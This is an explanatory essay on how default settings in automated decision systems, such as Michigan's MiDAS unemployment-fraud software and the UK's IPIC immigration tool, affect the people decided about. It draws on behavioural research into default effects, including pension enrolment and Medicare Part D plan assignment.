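# How default settings in AI systems change outcomes for the people they affect

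## What a default is and where defaults sit in an AI deployment

A default is the outcome that follows if the person who could act does nothing. If an employee never opens the pension paperwork, the employer's rules determine whether they are in the scheme. The automated systems that help governments, insurers, courts and hospitals make decisions about people contain many such settings. These determine whether a payment stops when a claimant doesn't answer a letter, or whether a claim goes through when no official opens the file. Somebody chose each setting or left it as they found it, and the effect on the claimant is the same either way.

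Most thinking about defaults comes from behavioural economics and law, and concerns simpler choices. Sunstein (2012), in *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, begins with organ donation. When he wrote, Austria had an opt-out rule, which presumed consent unless a person objected, and Germany had an opt-in rule, which required people to give consent. He cites consent rates of 99.9 percent in Austria and about 12 percent in Germany. His other cases include pension enrolment, green electricity and the sharing of browsing data.

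Designers cannot avoid setting a default. In Sunstein's example from contract law, an employer and an employee never discussed whether the employer needs a good reason to fire the employee, so a court has to decide the question when the employee is fired. A designer can require an active choice, where people decide for themselves, but some people will not choose. The default is then whatever happens without their choice, such as the application lapsing, the screen staying locked, or last year's arrangement continuing.

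### One benefit claim, step by step

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let software called MiDAS decide fraud cases automatically. The system is unusually well documented because claimants sued and the courts put its internal rules on record. The fullest description is in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The judge called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on logic trees, which are chains of if-then rules.

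That limits what we can learn from the case about current AI, though less than one might expect. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, distinguishes three kinds of automation: putting existing rules into code, training a model to imitate past human decisions, and training a model to predict an outcome. MiDAS is the first kind. An agency building the same system today might use a trained model to pick out suspicious claims, but people would still write the rules for reply deadlines, appeal deadlines and debt collection.

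Before any claimant appears, the vendor has already set defaults in the product, and they apply unless whoever installs it changes them. Michigan bought off-the-shelf software from FAST Enterprises, which configured nearly all of MiDAS and built the templates for its letters. This is common. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, observes that an organisation may deploy a system in which other people have already made many of the important choices.

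Amazon's face-matching tool provides a numerical example from policing. In 2018 the ACLU, a civil liberties group, used it to compare photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that the tool's default confidence threshold was 80 percent, and that it recommended 99 percent for uses where a highly accurate match matters (post excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, 2018). A police force that installed the tool without changing the threshold would have run it at 80 percent.

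In Michigan, an agency witness testified that the agency alone controlled the decision rules, or logic trees, and that the vendor, FAST, only coded them. But the textbook chapter warns that when a written policy is vague, programmers fill the gaps with their own judgment and end up making policy.

A rule then has to select which cases to flag. MiDAS flagged a claim when an employer's wage records did not fit the claimant's stated eligibility. By default, everyone else's payments continued without review. A system that produces scores also needs an escalation threshold, which is the score or rule that determines whether a case goes to a human or to closer review.

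Missing data also need a default, which is easy to overlook. The agency, on the advice of the consulting firm CSG, spread a claimant's earnings evenly across the weeks when the employer had not responded and the claimant had given no credible figures. Its records therefore showed Khadija Cole, one of the plaintiffs, earning exactly $733.45 every week from April 5 to June 28, 2014. She argues that she was flagged because of this averaging, not because of anything she did.

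When a reviewer (the official, clinician or judge who can accept or change what the system proposes) opens the flagged case, the system may show a prediction, a recommendation or both. People often confuse the two. A prediction is an estimate of how likely something is, such as a missed court date, while a recommendation proposes an action. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, points out that many different recommendations can fit the same prediction, because choosing a recommendation also requires a judgment about what matters.

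Albright studied bail in Kentucky, where a simple points system sorted defendants into low, moderate and high risk and judges saw the level. In June 2011 a new law attached a recommendation of no money bail to the low and moderate levels. The law did not change how risk was calculated. McKay (2025) shows in *Who decides?* how far the recommendation departed from judges' practice. Just before the law, 90 percent of cases scored low or moderate, and judges had released the defendant without money bail in only 32 percent of those.

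The arithmetic behind such a step is short. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, write c₁ for the cost of being cautious when there was no need (jailing someone who would have behaved) and c₂ for the cost of taking the risk when it goes badly (releasing someone who then offends or disappears). Caution is the better bet once the probability of the bad outcome exceeds

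c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

If wrongly jailing a defendant and wrongly releasing one count as equally bad, the cut-off is 50 percent, and a defendant with a 30 percent risk goes home. If wrongful release counts as four times as bad, the cut-off drops to 20 percent, and the same defendant, with the same prediction, stays in jail. An institution has to decide how bad each mistake is, because no amount of training data contains that judgment.

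A recommendation can act like a default, although strictly speaking it isn't one, since a judge who does nothing has not followed it and somebody still has to sign. McLaughlin and Spiess argue that reviewers may treat the recommended action as the default and feel a personal penalty for departing from it. They argue that a bare risk score can work the same way, as when a doctor reads a high score as advice to order the test. Institutions can also make it harder to depart from a recommendation. CSG proposed that MiDAS should recommend decisions to an examiner, and that any override (a decision to depart from the recommendation) should be "pended and routed to a manager for approval", so disagreeing with the computer would have taken two people instead of the one needed to agree.

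That was only a consultant's proposal. The system the agency ran could go from a flag to a fraud finding with no examiner involved, usually at night.

The fraud finding depended heavily on what happened if the claimant did not respond. MiDAS sent each flagged claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer for those who had chosen electronic mail and 14 for those on paper. If no answer came, the default was to find that the claimant had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Silence is very weak evidence of intent, and the software had no way to establish intent. CSG had suggested redesigning the questionnaire so that nobody would think answering was voluntary, but the agency's new form did not warn that failing to respond would lead to a fraud finding.

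Having a person decide a case did not necessarily help. The companies told the court that agency examiners, not software, had decided at least four of the five plaintiffs' cases. The judge replied that this missed the point, because staff applied the same logic trees as the software and so had to reach the same result.

The last default applied when a claimant did not appeal within 30 days. MiDAS automatically sent a demand for the money, a penalty and interest, then intercepted tax refunds. If that did not cover the debt, the agency garnished wages. The notices did not mention that claimants could appeal late if they had good cause. In *Automated Stategraft*, Kohl, a law professor who has represented these claimants, writes that the agency treats an unappealed finding as final even if the claimant never received it. Kohl also reports more than 60,000 fraud determinations with a 93 percent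 error rate, though counts of the people affected differ by source.

The last steps combined in Teddy Broe's case. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), he drew unemployment benefits in 2013. In July 2014 the agency found him ineligible and sent its notices to his online account, which he had stopped opening because he was no longer claiming benefits. He did not protest, and the bill exceeded $8,000. He wrote to the agency in April 2015, and in May it took his tax refunds. The agency first rejected his appeal as too late, but it reconsidered and decided in his favour in November 2015. It later repaid everything.

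### Who chooses, and who bears the result

Broe's position differs from that of Sunstein's pension saver. In the textbook case, the person choosing can see the default, can easily opt out, and lives with the result. An employer enrols its staff automatically, and employees who would rather have the cash can fill in a form. The employees who could fill in the form are also the ones who may end up with too little saved. Sunstein acknowledges that his argument assumes opting out is easy and carries essentially no burden, and that freedom of choice shrinks as that burden grows.

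In a benefit system, several people make choices before the affected person does anything. An agency writes the logic trees, a vendor ships the settings, and a reviewer accepts the recommendation. None of them bears the loss if a wrong outcome takes away that person's tax refund, and their own incentives may even run against that person's interests. McKay notes that in bail and lending, a decision-maker's mistakes are visible only after a lenient decision. A released defendant's failure to appear is on record, but nobody can observe that a jailed defendant would have turned up. Mistakes in stopping benefits can be hidden in a similar way. If an entitled person neither replies nor appeals, the agency records another case of fraud caught. Kohl reports that Michigan's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million about a year after MiDAS started.

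The contrast is not absolute. Organ donation rules also greatly affect patients on the waiting list, who choose nothing, and claimants in Michigan could answer the agency. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, had asked for electronic notices and understood that checking them was her job. She admitted to periodically deleting the agency's emails once her benefits had ended. An agency can fairly say that it must be able to act when people ignore their post, but the size of the consequence is harder to defend. In her case, the agency demanded repayment of $7,095 in benefits plus a penalty of $28,380.

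Dividing the choices among so many people also makes it hard to say who should answer for the result. FAST argued that the state had told it what to do, but the federal court refused to dismiss the claims against the company on that ground. In 2023 an appeals court ruled for the agency's supervisors. According to Justia's summary of the decision, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures violated any clearly established law. By then the Michigan Supreme Court had allowed claimants to seek money damages from the state, seven years after the agency switched off the automatic fraud decisions.

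### The arithmetic of a wrongful loss

A wrongful loss happens when an entitled person loses a payment, a service or their freedom because of the system's decision. For a system in which silence stops payment, a rough count needs four numbers:

Wrongful losses = N × f × e × (1 − r)

N is the number of people the system checks, and f is the share it flags. Among the flagged people, e is the share who are entitled, and r is the share of those entitled people who get the error corrected in time.

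In an invented example, an agency checks 10,000 people and flags 10 percent, or 1,000. Of these, 60 percent are entitled to their payment, so the agency has flagged 600 people wrongly and 400 correctly. Half of the 600 sort out the error before the deadline, and the other 300 lose their payment.

If one line of the procedure is changed so that payment continues until an investigator has made a finding, entitled people no longer lose their money by not responding. However, up to 400 ineligible people continue to be paid until an investigator reaches their cases. Only the default differs between the two versions, since the model produces the same flags and the same errors in both.

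An e of 60 percent is realistic. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that in a British check on child benefit, 59 percent of investigated matches proved eligible or dropped out after payroll checks. The later rollout of that check gave people a month to reply before suspension. Michigan's 93 percent measures wrong findings of fraud, so it is not a value of e. A person can be innocent of fraud without being entitled to every dollar. Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, conceded that she had reported her wages incorrectly and said it was a mistake.

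The formula also gives a rough idea of which repairs would prevent the most losses. If the vendor improves the model until only 30 percent of flagged people are entitled, which would be difficult, the 300 losses fall to 150. If the agency leaves the model alone but writes a clearer letter, answers the phone and lengthens the deadline until 90 percent of errors are fixed in time, the losses fall to 60.

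Broe got all his money back, but roughly six months after the agency took it, so his case was not corrected "in time" and counts as a loss. The 300 people who did get through before the deadline still had to find the letter, understand it and prove their case, and the formula leaves out that effort.

The cost of the lenient default depends on how quickly investigators work. At $500 a month each, also an invented figure, 400 ineligible people cost the agency at most $200,000 for each month a decision takes, and the agency may later recover some of that.

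## How strongly people keep to defaults, and why

Almost every correction of a wrong decision starts when someone leaves a default by answering a letter or filing an appeal. The share of errors corrected in time (r in the formula for wrongful losses) therefore depends on how many people leave a default when they can, and on whether more of them leave when they would lose more by staying. Dozens of experiments, mostly about pensions, donations and shopping, measure how many people leave. There is much less evidence on whether larger losses make people more likely to leave, and the best of it comes from a US drug insurance programme that assigned poor older people to plans by lottery.

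### How large the effect is

A court case over worthless subscriptions gives a clean comparison of two defaults. Suntasia, an American telemarketing firm, had charged hundreds of thousands of customers an average of $239 each. *New frontiers*, an article for market researchers by Hollingworth and Barker, describes how a research team compared ways of cancelling. When the subscription ended unless the customer objected, 99.8 percent of customers let it end, compared with 36.4 percent who cancelled when they had to act to do so.

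Stickiness, the share of people who stay with a default, was 99.8 percent under automatic cancellation and 63.6 percent under automatic renewal. The default effect is the difference in the share of people who end up with a given outcome under each default, which here is 63 percentage points. An institution needs both numbers, because high stickiness can mean that most people were happy with the default. If 97 of 100 employees would have joined the pension anyway, automatic enrolment will have high stickiness but barely change how many people join.

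Sixty-three points is unusually large. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis of studies up to May 2017 that compared an opt-in version of a choice with an opt-out version. It pooled 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people and found an average effect of d = 0.68, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83.

The statistic d puts different outcomes on one scale:

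d = (average under opt-out − average under opt-in) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individuals typically differ from one another. Suppose employees' saving rates have a standard deviation of 5 percent of pay. A d of 0.68 then means that people save an extra 3.4 percent of their pay on average under opt-out. If saving rates follow a bell curve, the average person under opt-out saves more than about three quarters of the people under opt-in. In the 38 of 58 results that involved yes-or-no choices, opt-out raised the share of people who ended up with the option by an average of 27 percentage points, which would take a sign-up rate from 40 to 67 percent.

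The effect varies widely around the average. Opt-out had a statistically significant positive effect in 46 of the 58 results, no significant effect in ten, and a significant negative effect in two, where fewer people ended up with the option when it was the default. Chance differences between samples explain only about 2 percent of the variation. Someone planning a new default can therefore expect it to have an effect, but can't tell from the average how large it will be.

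Jachimowicz and colleagues tried to explain the variation with three reasons why people might keep to a default:

- *Endorsement:* people take the default as advice from whoever set it.
- *Ease:* staying takes less effort than leaving.
- *Endowment:* people treat the default as something they already have, and giving it up feels like a loss.

Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design would trigger each reason for keeping a default (endorsement, endowment and ease). Default effects were about 0.3 of a standard deviation larger for each additional point on the coders' scales for endorsement or endowment. Ease made no detectable difference. Defaults also worked better for consumer purchases and less well for environmental choices. A model that included all these factors still left most of the variation unexplained.

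The experiments hardly varied how difficult it was to opt out, which may explain the null result for ease. Real institutions vary it a great deal. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite Chile, where people could once refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card but later needed a notarised statement. Appealing against a benefit decision is much closer in difficulty to getting a notarised statement than to ticking a box, so the average effect may well underestimate how strongly people keep to defaults in that setting.

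Endorsement probably matters there too. Hollingworth and Barker cite a survey by Which?, a British consumer group, in which 48 percent of respondents thought the minimum repayment on a credit card statement was the amount the lender recommended. Someone who takes a lender's minimum as advice could easily take an agency's "our records show you are not eligible" as the judgment of a person who had checked.

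### Whether the averages can be trusted

Defaults are one kind of nudge, Thaler and Sunstein's term for a change in how a choice is presented that forbids nothing and leaves financial incentives roughly unchanged. Reminders, simpler letters and comparisons with neighbours are also nudges. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects of nudges of all kinds and found an average of d = 0.43. Two other teams soon re-analysed the same data to correct for publication bias, which arises when researchers and journals leave disappointing results unpublished, and got averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

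If those corrections are right, default effects may be an artefact as well. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, a blog post on the dispute, traces the near-zero figures to both teams' assumption that the true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. A bell curve centred near zero has about as many negative effects as positive ones, but 91 percent of the published effects are positive. The near-zero figures therefore imply that many nudges backfired and were never published.

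Those studies may exist, but the data would look the same if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired. We cannot tell from the published results alone which explanation is right. Even in the re-analysis with the lower average, the effects in the intended direction average d = 0.44 after the correction, compared with 0.26 in the other re-analysis.

Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, object to the averaging itself. They looked up the largest and smallest effects on food choice in the data. The largest, d = 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served 50% more pasta on some days, and customers ate more of it. The smallest, d = −0.24, came from an imaginary restaurant menu that listed vegetarian dishes in a separate section. The mean of the two, 1.42, doesn't help anyone plan a menu or a portion size.

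This objection is persuasive, and it also applies to the 0.68 average for defaults, although comparisons of opt-in with opt-out are a much narrower category than "nudges". Simmons and colleagues themselves count organ donation defaults among the nudges with plainly large effects. They suspect that researchers often skip such studies because the answer is already known. The default data slightly support this suspicion. When Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for missing studies, the test indicated that eight results with large effects were absent, and filling them in raised the average to 0.80. They advise caution because such tests are unreliable when results vary so much.

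*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) analysed the complete records of two American "nudge units", teams that run behavioural trials for government agencies. Across 126 trials with more than 23 million people, the average nudge raised take-up of the desired behaviour by 1.4 percentage points. The average in a comparison set of 26 academic papers was 8.7 points. Small samples combined with selective publication could account for the whole gap.

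But the 1.4-point figure doesn't measure the effect of defaults, because DellaVigna and Linos left out default changes, which appeared in only one trial. They write that institutional constraints largely stop the units from changing defaults, and that default changes tend to have larger effects. The units mostly tested better communication, such as clearer letters, reminders and personal touches. An agency that keeps a harsh default and only rewrites the letter should therefore expect a small gain, and probably nothing like the improvement from 50 to 90 percent corrected in the invented example earlier, which also assumed staff on the phones and a longer deadline.

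### When people leave

Many people leave a default that is far from what they want. *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* (Beshears, Guo and colleagues, 2023) examines a British pension plan that enrolled new staff at 12 percent of pay. That rate was probably poor for nearly everyone, because the employer added nothing to the first 12 percent but matched the next 6 percent pound for pound. After a year, only 25 percent of employees were still at the default. In six comparable groups from earlier research, with a 3 percent default, between 33 and 71 percent had stayed.

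The same employees were far more passive about the default investment. Two thirds of them left their money in it for the whole of the first year, and most of those people had changed their contribution rate, so a person can be alert to one default and passive about another on the same form. Beshears and colleagues suggest that employees had some idea of how much they wanted to save but little idea of how to invest it, though the default fund may also have suited many of them.

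Lower-paid employees were more likely to stay at 12 percent. Those still at that rate earned about a third less than would be expected from the pattern among their colleagues. Beshears and colleagues concluded that the rate's suitability for these employees could not fully explain this, and that lower-paid staff face higher barriers to making the decision at all. The evidence comes from one firm, with no group hired under an opt-in rule for comparison. If the pattern is general, poor people would be more likely to keep the defaults in systems that make decisions about them, even when those defaults don't suit them.

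Smaller cases fit the idea that people reject a default once it becomes bad enough. Hollingworth and Barker describe an experiment with the heating at the OECD's offices. Lowering the default temperature by one degree in winter reduced the average setting. Lowering it by two degrees worked less well, because enough people felt cold and turned the heating up. They also describe a hospital system in Pennsylvania that made cheaper generic drugs the default, after which generic prescribing rose from about 75 percent to 98.4 percent. Doctors still overrode the default 20 to 25 percent of the time for levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose brand and generic versions can differ. Those doctors were experts using a familiar screen, unlike a claimant reading an unfamiliar letter.

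*The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments on decision time, one of them with a nationally representative sample. Making the desired action the default gave it a clear advantage when people decided quickly, but a trivial advantage or none when they took longer. This supports longer deadlines only if people use the extra days to think about the decision, and the participants in these experiments were already looking at the choice.

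#### Effects that fade

People can also stay with a pension default and end up not much better off than without it. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) compared 62,430 employees hired just after their firms introduced automatic saving with 55,937 hired just before. Some of the nine firms enrolled new staff automatically, some raised contributions automatically each year, and some did both. A simple projection from the first year of employment gives an average increase in saving of 2.6 percent of income. The increase was 0.6 percent of income, or 77 percent smaller, once everything that happened later was included.

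Several things reduced the gain. Employees hired under the old rules caught up by raising their own contributions. Many people changed jobs, and some forfeited employer contributions because they left too early. Employees who left withdrew 42 percent of their balances in cash. Most employees also turned down the automatic increases. In 21 plans, 43 percent accepted the first increase, 36 percent the second and 29 percent the third. Earlier research had put acceptance at about 85 percent. In records from Vanguard, a large plan administrator, it is around 60 percent, so acceptance at the firms in this sample may be unusually low.

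*Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) also finds that the effect of automatic enrolment fades. In data from more than 100 American plans and a British survey, the gains were clear after 12 months but only modest after 36. Jonathan Reuter, a Boston College economist who reviewed this research, adds that people financed some of the extra saving with debt.

The effect of pension defaults fades largely because people who weren't enrolled by default have years to catch up and an easy way to do so. The effects of other defaults won't necessarily fade. A family whose benefit stops in March needs the money that month, and may miss rent even if it recovers the money in the autumn.

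#### Telling people about the default

Being open about a default might weaken its effect. The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested in 2009 that such nudges "work best in the dark". In *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) pooled 117 effects from 23 publications in which some participants saw a message disclosing the nudge and others did not. Defaults accounted for 88 percent of the effects.

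Disclosure did not weaken the nudges. It made their effect on actual choices slightly stronger, by an average of g = 0.12 (g is d with a correction for small samples). Two standard corrections for publication bias made this gain indistinguishable from zero, although a third made it larger. The gain also disappeared when Bruns and colleagues used only studies that had a group with no nudge. Some disclosure messages asked participants to help the researchers, which could have inflated the result.

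Disclosure seems to make little difference to behaviour in the settings studied so far. Those settings are narrow: only two of the 117 effects came from the field, both about food, and nearly all the choices were hypothetical or involved small sums. Nobody in these experiments stood to lose a month's income. Still, the results don't support an institution's hope that announcing a bad default will make it harmless. The institution may owe people the explanation anyway, but it shouldn't rely on the explanation to make them switch away from the default.

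### A lottery for drug plans

Most of this evidence can't show whether people stay with a default because it suits them, because leaving is too much trouble, or because they never noticed they had a choice. A researcher could separate these explanations by assigning good and bad defaults at random, with real money and health at stake, and seeing who leaves. Medicare Part D, which insures older Americans for prescription drugs, has been assigning defaults in almost exactly this way.

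Private insurers run the plans. For people on low incomes, the government pays the premium up to a fixed amount, so some plans cost them nothing. It also covers nearly all of what they would pay at the pharmacy. In 2020 the remaining charge was $1.30 for a generic drug and $3.90 for a branded one. The plans therefore differ mainly in which drugs they cover. In New York in 2009, six of the nine free plans covered the cholesterol drug Lipitor.

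*The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* (Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues, 2023) uses the programme's records from 2007 to 2015. The programme assigns people by a very simple rule, without AI, but they are in the same position as people affected by an AI system's defaults. They get a letter about an outcome that a system has picked for them, and they have to act to change it.

When a person already on Medicaid (the public insurance for people on low incomes) turns 65, the programme picks one of the free plans at random and writes to tell them. They can choose another plan before the cover starts, or at the beginning of any month afterwards. Before the start date, 16 percent chose for themselves and 84 percent went into the plan they were assigned. Five years later, only 45 percent had ever made an active choice. Most people had at least five free plans available, so at most about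 one in five would have been assigned their favourite by chance, which is too few to explain why so many kept the default.

People may stay in their plans because switching is a nuisance, and the programme's yearly price adjustment provides a way to test this. Insurers submit their premiums, and the government then sets the subsidy from a regional average. If a plan's premium is below the subsidy, the plan stays free, and the people assigned to it by lottery stay by default. If the premium is above the subsidy, the programme moves those people to another free plan, chosen at random, unless they object. Insurers cannot know exactly what the subsidy will be, so people in plans priced just below it should be similar to people in plans priced just above it.

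About 97 percent of people just above the line changed plans, nearly all because the programme moved them, compared with fewer than 1 percent of people just below it. If people had been staying put to avoid the nuisance of a new plan, many would have objected to the transfer, since they could have kept their old plan by paying a premium of a few dollars a month.

That premium could distort the comparison, since even a small charge puts some people off. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues checked this by looking at people who had originally chosen the same plans for themselves, whom the programme never moves by default. Their rate of switching rose by about 20 points at the line, so price could account for at most a quarter of the effect. Only 0.5 percent of those reassigned went back to their old plan during the following year.

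Drug spending fell by 6.4 percent, or about $213 a year from a base of $3,329, among people whose default changed, compared with people whose default stayed the same. Lower spending doesn't necessarily harm patients, who may switch to cheaper drugs that work just as well. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues treat 2.1 percent as a lower limit for the fall, based on the extreme assumption that all drugs in the same class are perfect substitutes. They also found a fall of about 6 percent for diabetes, depression, high blood pressure and asthma drugs, which are risky to go without. Spending on other medical care rose slightly, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether anyone became sicker.

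The lottery gave some people a plan that covered all the drugs they took and others a plan that covered few of them. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues ranked the available plans for each person by the share of that person's previous prescriptions they would cover. People who drew a plan in the worst fifth of their ranking cut their drug spending by 12.6 percent, compared with 4.3 percent for everyone else who faced reassignment.

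People who drew the worst defaults were only 2.3 percentage points more likely to make an active choice than people who drew the best ones, and 1.5 points more likely than everyone who drew a better one. If people left defaults that hurt them, these differences should have been much larger.

The gap in how often people made an active choice stayed small even among those with the most to lose. In the tenth of the sample whose available plans differed most, being assigned the worst plan cost people nearly 30 percent of their drug spending, or about $1,112. Of the people assigned the worst plan, 7.6 percent made an active choice, compared with 3.4 percent of those assigned the best. The rest of those assigned the worst plan stayed in it even though it did not cover much of their medicine, which they would have found out at the pharmacy counter, and they could have left the next month.

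### Two models of staying put

Economists usually explain default effects with some version of an *effort-cost model*. Let L be what a person loses by staying with the default instead of taking their best alternative, and let k be what it costs them to leave, counting time, hassle and thought. The person leaves when

L > k.

People then often keep a mildly bad default but rarely a terrible one. The most anyone can lose is k, because anyone who would lose more by staying will accept the loss of k and opt out. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues call models of this kind "frictional".

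In an *attention model*, a person notices that there is a decision to make with some probability q, and q has nothing to do with L. A reminder arrives on a quiet day, or a niece happens to ask about the insurance. On average the person loses

(1 − q) × L,

which has no upper limit, because a worse default does not wake anybody up. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues call this a "mental gap".

The difference is small for minor losses and very large for serious ones. The table below uses a k of $250, which is Choukhmane's estimate for American pension savers, and a q of 8 percent, close to the share of people who left the worst drug plans in the high-stakes group. It assumes that leaving costs nothing once a person has noticed.

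| Loss from staying (L) | Average cost to the person, effort-cost model | Average cost to the person, attention model |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $92 |
| $1,000 | $250 | $920 |
| $5,000 | $250 | $4,600 |

The drug plan results look much more like the right-hand column. But a defender of the effort-cost model could reply that k differs between people. Some find paperwork easy and leave any default they dislike, while others find it so hard that they would keep the default at any realistic loss. The share of people who leave at a given loss is then the share whose k is below that loss.

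Brot-Goldberg and colleagues worked out how k would have to be distributed. In the high-stakes group, 3.4 percent left even when the draw was good and they had nothing to gain, so their k must be about zero. Another 4.2 percent left only when the draw was bad. The remaining 92.4 percent stayed even then, so their k must exceed $1,040 (the $1,112 of lost drugs minus at most $72 in premiums for returning to the old plan). Almost nobody would have a k between these extremes. This would be a strange distribution, especially as these plans had no deductibles to compare and an official website would suggest the best match.

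The $1,040 estimate depends on people valuing a dollar's worth of drugs at a dollar. If they valued it at 30 cents, the threshold would drop to about $260, close to Choukhmane's figure. It is hard to believe that people value insulin or an asthma inhaler so little, but the two estimates are closer than they first appear.

A second test does not depend on what the drugs are worth. If k is a stable trait, the same people should leave the default every time. On the numbers above, only about 4 percent should choose in one round and not in another. When a plan leaves the market, the programme assigns everyone in it to a new plan by default, including those who had chosen the old one. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues found 32,852 people in this position and compared how each had entered the old plan with how they entered the next one.

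Of the people studied, 26.5 percent had made an active choice on one occasion but not on the other. Only about a quarter of those who had chosen the old plan themselves chose again. In a statistical model fitted to these sequences, lasting differences between people accounted for a third of the variation in attention, and temporary shocks accounted for the rest.

This does not rule out the effort-cost model entirely, because a person's k could vary over time, for instance with illness or exhaustion. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues accept that they can't exclude this, but point out that people would have to be worn out so badly and so often that they ignored losing hundreds of dollars' worth of medicine. In practice, such a model would be very hard to distinguish from random attention.

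The attention model is not exactly right either. Active choice rose from 3.4 to 7.6 percent as the loss (L) grew, so q depends somewhat on L. "Attention" also has to cover more than noticing. A person whose pharmacist turns them away has noticed a problem, but may not know that another plan would cover the drug or that they are allowed to switch.

#### Which model fits which people

The pension evidence points more towards effort. Far more employees left a 12 percent default than a 3 percent one, whereas they should have left both at the same rate if attention had nothing to do with the stakes. Choukhmane can reproduce pension savers' behaviour with an opt-out cost of about $250, while earlier studies had to assume thousands of dollars. According to Choukhmane, the figures differ because workers who save nothing now can save more later, so they lose less by doing nothing than the earlier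 studies assumed.

An experiment in Afghanistan also supports the explanation based on effort. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, randomly varied the terms of a savings account linked to employees' salaries. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as a 50 percent top-up from the employer would have. They ran further experiments to separate the possible causes and concluded that the main ones were the mental effort of thinking through different savings plans and a tendency to weigh today's trouble more heavily than later gains.

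These findings may be compatible with the drug plan results if the relative importance of effort and attention depends on the situation. An employee who loses 12 percent of their pay can see the deduction on every payslip and probably knows that the rate is adjustable. It is less obvious to a low-income patient with a rejected prescription how to fix the problem. People affected by automated decisions about benefits seem more like the patient. They tend to be poor, the rules are unfamiliar to them, and the loss often comes from a process they did not know was running.

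Teddy Broe in Michigan, for example, had stopped opening the agency's notices, so the size of his $8,000 bill could not influence him. Protesting it would almost certainly have taken far less than $8,000 worth of effort.

One case proves little, and Brot-Goldberg and colleagues say that people might respond to threats outside the range they studied, such as large fines or prison. An agency could check whether higher stakes bring more replies by comparing reply rates in its own records for letters with $200 and $8,000 at stake. If the rates are about the same, a harsher penalty for silence will mostly add to the losses of people who were never going to reply.

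## How an AI recommendation becomes the official's default

A recommendation can act like a default, even though an official still has to sign the decision, because agreeing usually takes less work than disagreeing. An official who follows the recommendation can also share the blame if the decision turns out badly, and superiors may expect their staff to follow it.

The effort-cost model of savers and patients fits reviewers too, with one change. For a reviewer, the cost of leaving the default (k) includes the extra work of an override, the blame if it goes wrong and any trouble with a manager. But the loss from staying with it (L) falls on somebody else. A reviewer who can see that a recommendation is wrong therefore overrides it when

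w × L > k,

where w is the weight the reviewer gives to the affected person's loss. Suppose a wrongful detention costs the detainee the equivalent of $10,000, and an override costs the reviewer the equivalent of $200 in time and worry. With a w of one tenth, the reviewer overrides, because $1,000 is more than $200. With a w of one hundredth, the reviewer lets the detention stand, and would do so for any loss up to $20,000. In that model a saver's loss never exceeds k, but the detainee has no such protection.

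### Less work to agree

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses software called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to pick out migrants for enforcement action. It applies fixed rules to immigration records, without machine learning, and recommends a next step, such as preparing someone's case for removal from the country. A caseworker then accepts or rejects the recommendation, or in some versions puts it on hold.

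The Home Office's *IPIC* (2023), a user guide for staff who manage people who must report to the authorities, tells staff to confirm when they accept a decision, and to give a reason as well when they reject one. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a campaign group's complaint to the British data protection regulator, reports the same imbalance in every version of IPIC it examined. The versions differ in how much staff have to enter. One guide marks the free-text detail as optional, so the only extra work in that version may be picking a reason from a list.

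In several versions, including the one for removals, caseworkers also have more time to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International calls these features "design nudges" and argues that they encourage rubber-stamping, especially while the ministry is trying to clear a backlog.

Some of its evidence comes from the Home Office's own evaluation of IPIC, which noted an "increased accepted rate" compared with the previous way of working. The rate could have risen because staff checked less carefully or because they received better recommendations. The evaluation also found that when staff rejected a recommendation, they chose "not listed" as their reason disproportionately often. The list may have left out common reasons, or caseworkers may have wanted to get past it quickly.

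The Home Office says that its staff, not the software, make the decisions. According to the Information Commissioner's Office's *Decision notice* (2024), the ministry says that staff consider each recommendation, have no targets for accepting or rejecting them, and should reject any action they think inappropriate. If they accept a recommendation, they still have to enter the action in the main casework system for it to happen. The Commissioner accepted this explanation. However, the notice settled a freedom of information dispute about redacted documents, so it is weak evidence of how carefully caseworkers review recommendations.

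Rejecting a recommendation takes longer on the review screen, but accepting one may create more work later because accepted actions must be entered elsewhere. This also complicates the argument about effort. We would need to know how often caseworkers accept recommendations that are plainly wrong, and whether that changes when rejecting becomes easier.

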